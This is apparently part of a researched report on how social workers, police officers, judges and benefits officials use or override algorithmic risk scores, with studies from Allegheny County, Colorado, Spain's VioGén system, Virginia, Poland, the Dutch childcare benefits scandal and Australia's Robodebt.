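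A smaller gap could still be bad for children if the county achieved it by ignoring real danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore counted how often staff closed a report and the authorities then removed a child within six months. This fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. Investigations that confirmed none of the allegations fell by 18% for both groups. Such investigations rose among the abuse reports that the county must always investigate, so a general change in investigators' habits probably doesn't explain the fall. The racial gap in removals within three months also shrank by about half, although that estimate is less certain (significant only at the 10% level).

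These checks depend on later decisions by the county's own staff, such as removals. If investigators treat Black families more harshly, removals will overstate the danger to Black children. The study also has no second county for comparison. Its account of the screening gap assumes that nothing else in 2016 affected the treatment of Black and white families differently, and the earlier trends are consistent with that.

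Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool and co-wrote the 2017 report on its development. The result may still be right, and the county's commissioned evaluation, by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, also found smaller disparities in investigation rates, although it found that disparities in accuracy might have grown. But developers evaluating their own product make many small choices about periods, controls and outcomes, so independent replication would be more useful here than another favourable estimate from the same team.

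### What the randomised trials found

Three randomised trials avoid the weakness of before-and-after comparisons by showing staff the score for only some families.

Grimon and Mills ran a randomized trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. For roughly half of families, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years. Teams didn't have to use the tool, and no score triggered a default decision, but notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of cases when it was available. Families kept their assignment if they were reported again, so the researchers could compare children whose teams always had access with children whose teams never did.

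Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, which the child protection agency does not control. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital visits with an injury, or about 3 fewer per 100 children from a base of 17 (p = 0.068, above the usual 0.05 threshold). An index combining six kinds of visit, including injuries, substance exposure and avoidable emergency care, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had named the six components in advance but not how to combine them, though several other ways of combining them gave similar results. Children whose teams tried to open the score while it was temporarily unavailable did no better than the control group. The evidence for a benefit is decent, but one trial with p-values this close to 0.05 is not conclusive.

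The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they could see the score, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see it. Instead, they shifted their investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm. The model used only the family's history, not the new allegation, and many high-scoring families had recently been investigated, so another visit might have added little. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's past, which left more attention for what had changed. The discussion notes described earlier fit that account.

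The trial's findings on race are weaker. Teams investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children when they didn't have the score, and the difference largely disappeared when they did. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities across several disadvantaged groups. Grimon and Mills traced that result to a problem with a statistical command, and the corrected estimates, though still large, could be due to chance.

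*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a test of a score at a later stage, in Northampton County. Over 14 months, supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received the score alongside the usual records for a random share of 4,752 referrals. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and hardly changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

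Here the supervisors did move towards the score. The drop in later reports is encouraging, but harder to interpret than a drop in injuries. A child in foster care may be reported less often because different adults are caring for and observing the child, as well as because the child is safer.

The third trial took place in Douglas County, Colorado, where researchers also recorded the meetings. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports for about 12 minutes each. They found two decisions that changed in response to a high score.

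In the first case, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, one worker returned to the child's unexplained cuts. In the second, the team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a worker said they did not "feel comfortable". The team alerted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed a joint investigation. In both cases, the score prompted workers to re-examine evidence they already had.

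The figure of two reversals out of 207 understates the score's influence, because only some of the teams had access to the score and it could reverse a decision only where it conflicted with the team's view. However, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the scores and the decisions, which is further evidence that reversals were rare. The recordings come from the first period of use, and the workers knew that researchers were watching.

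The transcripts are most useful for showing how staff set a score aside. Teams found middling scores useless, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also gave the percentage of children at each score whom the authorities later removed, which might have helped, but nobody discussed it. When the score matched the team's view, staff welcomed it and moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues saw nobody question it. When it conflicted with their view, staff looked for what the software had got wrong. They said it gave too much weight to old reports or to a parent's drinking, or could not take into account that the family was already seeing a counsellor.

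Some of these objections were sound because the model did not include the current allegation. Others were guesses by people who had received three hours of training and, in some cases, had not read the materials. The one-sided scrutiny is a form of selective adherence. It kept the teams from following bad scores, but it also made them unlikely to correct a bad decision when the score was good.

### Why the findings differ

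| Study | Who decided | Default at high scores | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny | A screener and a supervisor | Investigate | Smaller racial gap, mostly at high scores |
| Grimon and Mills, Colorado | A team of about five | None | Fewer injury visits, same number of investigations |
| Eiermann and colleagues, Douglas | A team | None | Two decisions changed |
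| Baron and colleagues, Northampton | Supervisors, at a later stage | None reported | More placements and services at the highest risk |

The default is the most obvious difference, and the best evidence for its importance comes from within Allegheny, where the same staff used the same tool with a default for some reports and without one for others, and the lasting change came where the default applied. In a western US county with no default, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found that a score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families, had no such effect on high-risk ones and lost its influence over time, even as more teams consulted it. That study is weak support, however, because it compares morning meetings, which could display the score, with afternoon meetings, which could not, without establishing how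 the two differed before the launch. Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge that unreliable timestamps made this impossible. Vaithianathan develops such tools, though this result does not favor them.

Kentucky's bail recommendation was also a kind of default, but its effect faded. A Kentucky judge could depart from it with a few words on the phone, whereas in Allegheny a second person had to record reasons. Perhaps a default lasts only while departing from it still brings paperwork or the risk of blame, as the earlier model would predict.

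One result from the software fault doesn't fit this account well. Staff investigated families who should have had the mandatory flag at about the same rate whether the screen showed a high score or a low one. If the flag itself led staff to investigate, families who wrongly lacked it should have been investigated less often. Perhaps the affected families had histories so striking that anyone who opened the file would have sent an investigator. Or the launch may have led staff to read records more carefully in general, in which case some of the effect attributed to the default came from better reading.

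The Northampton results show that a score can shift decisions without an apparent default, and the stage of the case may explain why. Hotline staff decide whether a caller's allegation justifies a visit. A score built from past records can't determine that, so they have good reason to override it. Supervisors later decide how much attention a known family needs, which is closer to what a score measures when it predicts removal.

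Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that team discussion protects against automation bias, since colleagues can question one person's deference to the score. But teams in Douglas County and in the county Grimon and Mills studied worked in similar ways, and the score seems to have mattered more in the second. This may be because the teams saw the score at different stages. In Douglas County, teams discussed the report and agreed on an assessment before they opened the score, so a conflicting score had to change a decision they had already reached. In the other county, someone read out the allegation and then the score before the team deliberated, so the score could influence what they discussed before anyone had taken a position.

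The studies also measured different things. Eiermann and colleagues looked for visible changes in decisions. By that standard, the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial would also have looked nearly irrelevant, because high scores did not lead to more investigations. Eiermann and colleagues' 207 reports were also far too few to detect a difference of three hospital visits per 100 children. In the full Douglas County trial, which three of the transcript study's four researchers reported separately, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. Grimon and Mills say the pandemic disrupted the Douglas County trial and that it was too small to detect effects on children's outcomes. Scores could well help some children even if they seldom reverse a decision.

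Two studies suggest different answers to whether agencies should push staff harder to follow the score. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute the fall in missed cases to the high-risk reports, where the default applies. Grimon and Mills estimate that compulsory investigations for high-scoring children would have made outcomes in their county worse. Both could be right about their own county, since a compulsory visit is more useful where staff had been neglecting high-risk families than where they had just visited them.

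### Objections from families, lawyers and critics

Families and their lawyers object that they cannot see the scores. A parent who doesn't know the score can't point out that it is based on someone else's record or on a case that ended years ago. The Allegheny fault supports this complaint, because the software miscalculated scores for well over a year and no family could notice. Many parents don't know they have a score. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, when the agency closed a report, the family often never learned that anyone had reported them.

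Agencies usually reply that the score only informs a person's decision. Allegheny's leaders have said that the tool never makes the decision by itself, and Cheng and colleagues found nothing to contradict them. The county also keeps the score from investigators, so it should not directly influence a decision to remove a child. This partly addresses the concern about court cases. It does not help a family that is visited only because of the flag, and the visit itself can be frightening and intrusive. The agencies' reply would also fail in Northampton, where supervisors saw the score when placements were being considered, and placements rose.

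A second objection, made by critics quoted by the Pulitzer Center, is that data mostly about poor people plays too large a part in deciding families' fates. Poorer parents use public services that keep records, while wealthier parents pay privately for counselling or drug treatment. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated high-scoring families at similar rates in richer and poorer neighbourhoods, but the critics' concern is which families get high scores. Allegheny's removal of public assistance data addresses that concern more directly, although court, jail and child welfare records can still reflect poverty. Research elsewhere is mixed. Haim and Vaithianathan cite one study in which predictive tools increased investigations of poorer families in some counties of a state while disparities fell in others.

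Critics also argue that the models predict what agencies do rather than what parents do. Agencies request removals and courts order them, so a biased agency's decisions will train a biased model. Developers chose removal as the outcome to predict because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in the records. Grimon and Mills provide the best defence of that choice. In their control group, children with higher scores also had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. The scores do carry information about harm, but they may overstate it for groups that agencies watch more closely.

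On race, the disagreement is partly about what counts as success. "It's not decreasing the impact among Black families," said Logan Stapleton, a co-author of the study by Cheng and colleagues, in the Pulitzer Center's report. The study's figures support him, since the county investigated a larger share of Black children after the launch than before. Rittenhouse and colleagues can reply that the racial gap narrowed and that fewer Black children came to serious harm after staff had closed their reports. The rise in investigations will matter most to people who see an investigation mainly as surveillance, and the fall in serious harm will matter most to those who see it mainly as help.

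Virginia Eubanks, a critic of the Allegheny tool, and the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, an advocacy group, worry that a county short of money might one day let the score replace human judgment. Supporters say nobody intends this. FREOPP, a think tank that wants more agencies to adopt predictive tools, says the tools should "support, not direct" frontline staff. It also reports that the federal Administration for Children and Families published a brief on their potential in March 2026. Allegheny's high-risk protocol already goes beyond support, because it sets a default outcome and requires staff to justify any other. Haim and Vaithianathan found that showing staff a score alone had little lasting effect, and they suggest that agencies elsewhere consider a similar presumption for high-risk families.

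## Do police officers and judges follow the risk score?

Spain's police have used software called VioGén since 2007, with a default at least as strong as Allegheny's. When a woman reports violence by a current or former partner, an officer fills in a questionnaire and the software gives her a risk level, which determines how much protection the police must provide. Officials told the New York Times, in an investigation republished by The Star, that officers accept the level about 95% of the time. American judges depart from risk scores more often.

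### How VioGén sets a woman's protection

The questionnaire has 35 items, including whether the man used a weapon, whether his aggression has escalated in the last six months and whether the woman has told him she wants to leave. The officer answers them after interviewing her and checking any other evidence. The software gives each answer a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a risk level.

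*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a group that examines the social effects of algorithms, gives the score cut-offs for an earlier version of the system. A total above 21.9 meant medium risk, above 34.7 high and above 45.3 extreme. The designers wanted most grave cases to land above medium. They also wanted the number of women at each level to match the resources available to protect them, so a woman's level partly depends on how many officers Spain has.

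Women at low risk mainly get follow-up calls. Those at higher risk may get patrols past their home, a place in a shelter and police monitoring of the man's movements. Women at extreme risk get 24-hour protection. The risk level also sets the deadline for the next assessment. The deadlines below come from the current rules, *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025), and the case numbers come from *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026).

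| Risk level | Next assessment due within | Active cases, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 60 days with a court measure in force, otherwise 90 | 89,541 |
| Medium | 30 days | 16,405 |
| High | 7 days | 1,026 |
| Extreme | 72 hours | 20 |

Until 2025 there was also a "negligible" level below low. The protective measures for each level are compulsory and start at once, so an officer who does nothing further in effect accepts them. Officers can raise the level if they know something the form leaves out, but cannot lower it.

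### What the 95% figure hides

The figure is probably old. Eticas and the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* both trace it to a 2014 study, and Spain has revised the questionnaire since then. The figure also counts some disagreement as agreement. If officers can only raise the risk level, those who think it is too high have to leave it unchanged, and their cases count as acceptances.

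The rate at which officers agree with the software can't show how far they rely on it, because nobody has recorded what they would have decided alone. Officers also answer the software's questions, and some of these require judgement, such as whether a man has shown signs of extreme jealousy. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger may answer the doubtful questions in a way that raises the score, and then have no need to override it.

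Still, officers' working conditions encourage them to accept the score. A police union says that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. Raising a woman's risk level also commits colleagues to patrols and visits they may not have time for. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied on the software more when their workload rose during the pandemic.

Accepting VioGén's risk level is most dangerous when the officer has also collected poor information. In January 2022 Lobna Hemid reported that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack. A police report noted that she was tired and wanted to go home, and neighbours who had heard her screams said nobody interviewed them. VioGén rated her at low risk, and the police accepted the rating. Seven weeks later her husband stabbed her to death. To override the rating, the officer would have needed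 to know something the questionnaire had missed, and apparently had not looked for it.

In another well-known case, police officers may have lowered the algorithm's risk rating. Stefany González Escarraman reported her husband in 2016 after he punched and choked her, and he killed her about a month later. The Star attributes her "negligible" rating to VioGén. But Del Pozo Pérez (2023), describing a September 2020 ruling against the interior ministry in what appears to be the same case, reports that the algorithm rated the risk as low and officers recorded it as negligible without further inquiry. If so, the officers made the assessment worse, in a way that current rules forbid.

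### Killings after low scores

Current or former partners have killed 247 women since 2007 after a VioGén assessment, according to ministry figures from 2024. The ministry would not release the women's risk levels. The Times found levels for 98 women in reports by a judicial agency, and 55 of them, or 56%, had been rated at negligible or low risk.

Most women in the system have those ratings, so the number of victims who had them doesn't by itself show that the tool misses most of the danger. Eticas's figures show that between 2015 and 2021, 87% to 94% of active cases were at one of the two lowest levels. If the levels had nothing to do with the danger of being killed, around nine in ten victims should have come from those two levels. The actual share was lower, and killings were roughly five to twelve times as common, per case, at medium risk or above. This comparison is crude because the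 reviewed killings go back further than the case counts, and some active cases had started at a higher level. Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues, researchers at two universities in Valencia, also conclude that killings are proportionally more common at higher levels.

The ministry objects that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. The main score also estimates the chance of any new act of partner violence, including psychological abuse and breaches of court orders, rather than the chance of a killing. In 2019 the ministry added a separate scale that flags potentially lethal cases.

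Martínez Garay and colleagues show that even a good warning of that kind would mostly flag men who would not go on to kill. About 16 of the women killed each year had previously reported violence. If the lethal-risk scale catches 80% of them, it flags those 13 cases among about 11,000 in all. Courts would have to jail about 846 men to prevent one killing. The researchers think the flag is good grounds for more police protection but far too weak to justify pretrial detention. They also warn against judging the software by whether it ends the killings, because no algorithm could do that without unacceptable harm to people's rights.

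This means we can't tell from the share of deaths in low-rated cases whether officers would have done better by trusting the software less, but it doesn't excuse the 55 low ratings.

### The fall in repeat attacks

The ministry's main defence is that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since VioGén began. "If it weren't for this, we would have more homicides," said Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create the system.

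A change in who reports violence could produce a drop this large without making anyone safer. Suppose that 100 women report violence in the early years and 40 of them are attacked again. Later, as reporting becomes more common, 300 women report. A hundred of them are in the same danger as the earlier women, and 40 are attacked again. The other 200 are in less danger, and 5 are attacked again. The rate has fallen from 40% to 15% (45 in 300), but the women in the most danger are no safer. There is no evidence that this accounts for the whole Spanish decline, but the two percentages don't rule it out.

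Spain also passed a broad law on gender violence in 2004, so women gained help other than a risk score. Even if police protection caused the fall, the score may have contributed little. Officers who chose whom to protect without the score might have done as well, or worse.

The figures also depend on women returning to the police, because a woman who is attacked again and tells nobody appears in them as a success. Martínez Garay and colleagues raise this concern about women born abroad, who are over-represented at the lower risk levels. The ministry attributes this to their reporting new attacks less often after the first complaint. But between 2015 and 2021, about 13 per million foreign-born women were killed after an earlier report, compared with 2.5 per million women born in Spain. If foreign-born women return to the police less often for reasons other than being safe, the software will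 underestimate their risk, and officers who accept its levels will give them too little protection.

Outcomes at each level are also hard to interpret because protection may affect them. About 14% of women rated low risk reported further harm, which is close to the overall rate. This could mean that the levels separate women poorly by risk, or that they separate them well but extra protection brings the rate at higher levels down towards the average.

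A better study would compare women whose totals fell just below a cut-off with women just above it, as Albright did with defendants in Kentucky. It would need case data that the ministry has seldom given to outside researchers. López Ossorio told the BBC that an external audit could endanger the women in the system, and he dismissed the Eticas study because its researchers had no access to VioGén's data. That objection is somewhat unfair, because Eticas had offered to audit the system confidentially and for free.

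### What changed in 2025

In January 2025 the Spanish government announced an overhaul called VioGén 2. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), police must now enter more information, agencies can share it more easily and some women receive personal protection plans. The software can no longer rate anyone's risk as negligible.

Removing the "negligible" label is mainly a change in wording. Under the old rules, officers had to reassess women at negligible risk within 90 days and women at low risk within 60. The new rules, in force since 30 June 2025, split the low level in two, and women at that level without a court measure in force again wait up to 90 days for a reassessment. Still, a worried woman may well benefit if nobody tells her that her risk is negligible.

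Women also now have more chance to challenge a mistake, because officers must tell each woman her risk level, in a form that leaves a legal record, and explain the main reasons for it. When Eticas interviewed 31 women who had been through the old system, 35% said nobody had told them their risk level, and more than 80% described problems with the questionnaire. Eticas recruited the women through a survivors' network, so they may not be typical.

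The overhaul changed little about the officer's role. The rules give the officer the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the software, but still allow disagreement in only one direction.

There is little evidence yet on whether VioGén 2 works better. In October 2026, 84% of active cases were at low risk, about the same share as in the two lowest levels combined in 2024. By 23 November, partners or former partners had killed 47 women that year. Thirteen of them (28%) had reported violence before, close to the long-run share of about 30%, and eight had a restraining order in force when they died. Elia does not give the women's risk levels. Elia and *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia* (Baena, 2026) describe published statistics that count women at each level but not how often officers raised it, so there is no public update to the 95%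 figure.

More warnings also create more work. Baena reports 14,046 potentially lethal cases in August 2026, 17% more than a year earlier. The system recommends that courts assess such cases further. Bolaños (2026), in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*, reports that the units that assess victims are overloaded or do not yet exist. A specialist prosecutor quoted in the article calls VioGén 2 a "good" tool. But its warnings may achieve little if nobody has time to follow them up.

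### Virginia's judges and young defendants

Unlike Spanish police officers, judges rarely have to act on a risk score, and the law often requires them to consider more than risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies how judges in Virginia used the risk scores that the state introduced into felony sentencing in the early 2000s. For nonviolent offenders, a low score came with a recommendation to keep the person out of jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range, though judges could ignore the recommendations in both kinds of case.

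Judges responded to the risk score. Nonviolent offenders who scored just low enough for the tool to recommend diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended.

Virginia had hoped to lock up fewer nonviolent offenders without increasing crime. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders covered by the policy with others, before and after it began. Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones, and the two changes cancelled out. The overall incarceration rate did not fall, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, as in Kentucky.

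Age partly explains the tool's disappointing results. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long been more lenient with young defendants because they consider them less to blame. After courts began using the tool, young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

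Those departures are not necessarily mistakes. A judge may agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that prison is the wrong punishment. The judge has to choose a just sentence, and the tool estimates only risk. For the same reason, studies that count every release of a high-risk defendant as a failed prediction may overstate how badly judges predict.

The tool's own limits probably mattered as well. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac's predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. The scores did sort defendants into groups with different average risks, but it is unclear how much they added to what judges could already see in the file. Stevenson and Doleac also found no sign that prison had made high-risk people more likely to reoffend, an effect that could have hidden a benefit from the tool.

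### When bail judges override the algorithm

Bail decisions are a better test of whether overrides improve predictions, because the judge's legal task is narrower. In the large mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges may consider only whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before the case ends. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020.

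The judges saw two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, along with the details behind them. The top score for new arrests triggered a recommendation to detain. Judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases, compared with 5% in Spain. They rejected 12% of recommendations to release but 54% of recommendations to detain.

The economists wanted to know whether these overrides showed better judgement than the algorithm's. A lenient judge will usually have more defendants who miss court or face arrest, simply because more of them are free, so comparing raw rates would punish leniency. They therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

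effect of the judge's discretion = *M* − *A*

Here *M* is the share of the judge's released defendants who later missed court or faced a new arrest, which the researchers call misconduct. *A* is what that share would have been if the algorithm had released the same proportion of defendants, starting with those who had the lowest scores. A positive result means the judge chose worse than the algorithm.

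The court records contain *M* but not *A*, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained (the selective labels problem again). To estimate *A*, the researchers relied on the court's shift system, which assigns cases to judges roughly at random. Judges therefore see similar defendants, but they release different shares of them.

Suppose the algorithm would release the 75% of defendants with the lowest scores. The following invented figures show how two judges decide those defendants' cases.

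| | Share of the group released | Misconduct among those released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | 80% | 12% |
| Judge B | 90% | 13% |
| Estimate if everyone were released | 100% | 14% |

Judge B releases more of the group, and misconduct among the released defendants is slightly higher. Extending the line to the point where 100% of the group is released gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14% for the algorithm. A third judge also releases 75% of all defendants but chooses them personally. If 17% of those defendants miss court or face a new arrest, this judge's choices have added 3 percentage points to the misconduct rate. The researchers repeated the exercise at many cut-offs to match every judge's release rate.

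On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to override.

The result depends heavily on extending the line. With no assumptions about the detained defendants, the share of judges doing worse could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. But the line doesn't have to go far, because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score, and several other ways of drawing it gave similar answers.

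The judges might also have been pursuing some other aim, as in Virginia. The results were similar when the economists counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crime, so a special concern with violence doesn't seem to explain them. Cash bail is harder to rule out, because the study counts defendants who can't pay it as detained, even if the judge expected them to be released. Judges who did worse than the algorithm used cash bail more, so some of their apparent mistakes may have been in judging what defendants could pay rather than the risk they posed.

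The judges who outperformed the algorithm overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an audit of override rates could not have identified them. They were less likely than their colleagues to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm did not consider, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

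The less successful judges reacted more strongly to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. Forbidding overrides would have prevented these reactions, but it would also have prevented the useful overrides that a few judges made. The city couldn't easily have exempted those judges, because the estimates are too imprecise to identify them individually.

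### Citing a score for a decision already made

A judge can also mention a score without having been guided by it. The sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four American criminal courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024) and found that they used bail scores selectively. The judges relied on the scores to move quickly through routine cases, set them aside when they thought a charge was too serious, and cited them to support decisions they already favoured.

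The same thing may have happened on a larger scale under Virginia's sex offender policy. The tool could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall after it was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac hypothesise that a low score protected judges from political blame for leniency, which resembles Albright's explanation for Kentucky. Many of the judges they interviewed described a fear of such blame.

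Judges in Virginia also gave lenient sentences to high-scoring white defendants more often than to black defendants with the same scores. That looks like selective adherence in real courts, although the defendants may have differed in ways the scores did not capture.

In Spain, the judge who refused Escarraman a restraining order cited her VioGén rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. The rating may have led the judge to refuse, or it may have been used to justify a refusal the judge would have made anyway. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in a gender violence court in Málaga, told the BBC that she sometimes grants orders to women with low ratings and sometimes sees no danger where the rating is medium or high. No systematic study shows how often judges follow the rating or depart from it.

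Judges' written reasons are poor evidence of whether they follow the risk score. If judges cite scores mainly when they agree with them, the scores will look more influential in the court file than they were. Researchers would learn more by recording some judges' decisions before and after they see the score, and checking whether judges who did not change their decisions still cite it.

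## How do benefits offices and health insurers use scores and predictions?

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could override the result, but early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, even less often than Spanish police officers override their software.

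### Poland's three profiles

The software used 24 pieces of data, according to *Poland*, a case study by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. Clerks recorded eight of them when a person registered, including age, gender, disability and time out of work. The rest came from an interview at a computer. The questions sounded open-ended, but the clerk had to fit the answers to fixed lists. When asked about the main obstacle to finding work, a person might describe a sick mother and a cancelled bus route, but the clerk had to pick one of 22 options. The software turned the answers into a score and the score into a profile.

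| Profile | Share of unemployed people | Who was in it | Help on offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 2–5% | Qualified, active people likely to find work soon | Little, though sometimes training vouchers or money to start a business |
| II | About two-thirds | People who lacked some skills or education but seemed promising | The widest range of programmes |
| III | About 30% | People with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness, disability or addiction | In practice, very little |

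A clerk could affect the outcome by choosing how to record the answers or by rejecting the profile. The law gave unemployed people no right to learn how the software had worked out their profile, to challenge it or to ask for a person to reconsider it, although many complained under general administrative law.

According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks rarely overrode the system mainly because they lacked time, but also because they feared what supervisors would do if someone later questioned the decision. Excessive trust in the software is a poor explanation, since 44% of local job centres said in an official evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Those figures describe offices, not individual clerks, but staff evidently accepted results from a system that many of them didn't value.

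Clerks may also have thought an override pointless, because moving someone from the third profile to the second only let that person apply for help that the office often could not afford. In 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people got a place on any employment programme.

However, the override rate probably understates how much staff shaped the results. In many offices the computer in effect decided, but others treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment, and staff sometimes adjusted the result to suit the unemployed person. A clerk could do this without recording an override by choosing a different answer from the list, much as a Spanish officer can with VioGén's questionnaire. Some unemployed people also learned to influence their own scores after the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained and published the interview questions and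 scoring rules.

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, used quantitative and qualitative evidence to study how Polish staff oversaw the system. She argues that earlier research focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected their circumstances. She identifies four groups of factors that shaped oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

Poland offers plausible examples of each factor. Policy tied each profile to a fixed range of help and gave unemployed people no right to challenge it. The organisational factors were clerks' shortage of time and fear of supervisors. Professionalism may explain why some offices still made their own assessments, if staff there saw that as their job. The technology reduced complicated lives to lists of ready-made answers. If these factors explain the low override rate, training clerks to be more sceptical of software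 would have done little to raise it, because many already were.

Even a diligent clerk could not have corrected the scoring rules. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the rules scored women differently from men, and that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile. It called the system ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against the system on the narrower ground that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the system used. The government then abolished it.

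### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials who reviewed applications for childcare benefit had less information than Polish clerks, who at least knew which answers had gone into a profile.

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk model, trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications, to score how likely a new application was to contain errors. An official manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the official received no information about why an application had scored so high. The official therefore could not tell whether the score reflected the family's income, its childcare hours or something irrelevant.

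One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. A reviewer who could not see the indicators had no way to notice that the model used nationality, or to discount it.

The score determined which families officials examined, although it did not formally decide any case. This selection can produce unequal treatment even if every review is fair. Suppose that 10% of applications from both Dutch and foreign parents contain an error. If officials review half of the foreign parents' applications and a tenth of the Dutch parents', they will find errors in 5% of all foreign parents' applications and 1% of all Dutch parents'. If the authority then treats every unchecked application as correct and trains its next model on the results, foreign parents will appear five times as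 prone to error. Reviewers could not correct this by being careful, because they see only the applications the model selects.

Officials' strict application of the law after the review did most to ruin families. A family could lose the whole year's allowance over a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. Parents then had to repay sums that often ran to tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019, so a sympathetic reviewer would have had limited room to be more lenient.

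The risk model selected only some of the victims. In some of the best-known cases, fraud investigators suspected a childminding agency and stopped the benefits of the parents who used it. Those parents would have suffered the same harm without the model. The scandal is therefore weaker evidence about algorithms than its reputation suggests. It does show that manual review gives people little protection when reviewers are not told why a case was selected and the penalty is out of proportion to the mistake.

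A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and the tax authority, but also parliament for passing such a harsh law and the administrative courts for upholding it for years. The government resigned the following month. A second, broader parliamentary inquiry reported in February 2024 that all three branches of the state had failed, and warned that it could happen again.

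### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, largely removed the official who would have checked the software's result. The software compared two sets of records and did some arithmetic, but made no predictions.

People on Australian welfare benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the tax office holds annual totals from their employers. When the two disagreed, a compliance officer used to investigate, if necessary by asking employers for pay records. Officers handled roughly 20,000 such cases a year. Under Robodebt, software sent people letters asking them to confirm or correct their earnings online, and at its height the scheme started about 20,000 cases a week. If someone did not answer or could not find the payslips, the software averaged the annual total across fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

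Averaging annual income across fortnights can produce false debts, as an invented case shows. A student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year and truthfully reports no earnings. The software averages her annual total of A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 a fortnight. It then treats A$500 as undeclared earnings in every fortnight of her claim, or A$6,500 in all, and issues a demand for repayment of benefits on that basis.

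An officer who asked for her payslips would have seen the mistake at once. The scheme instead left her to disprove the debt, sometimes with documents from years earlier, and the debt stood if she didn't. Putting an officer back in the process would not have been enough, because an officer told to use the average would have arrived at the same false debt. The law did not allow the department to establish a debt that way, whether a person or a computer did the calculation.

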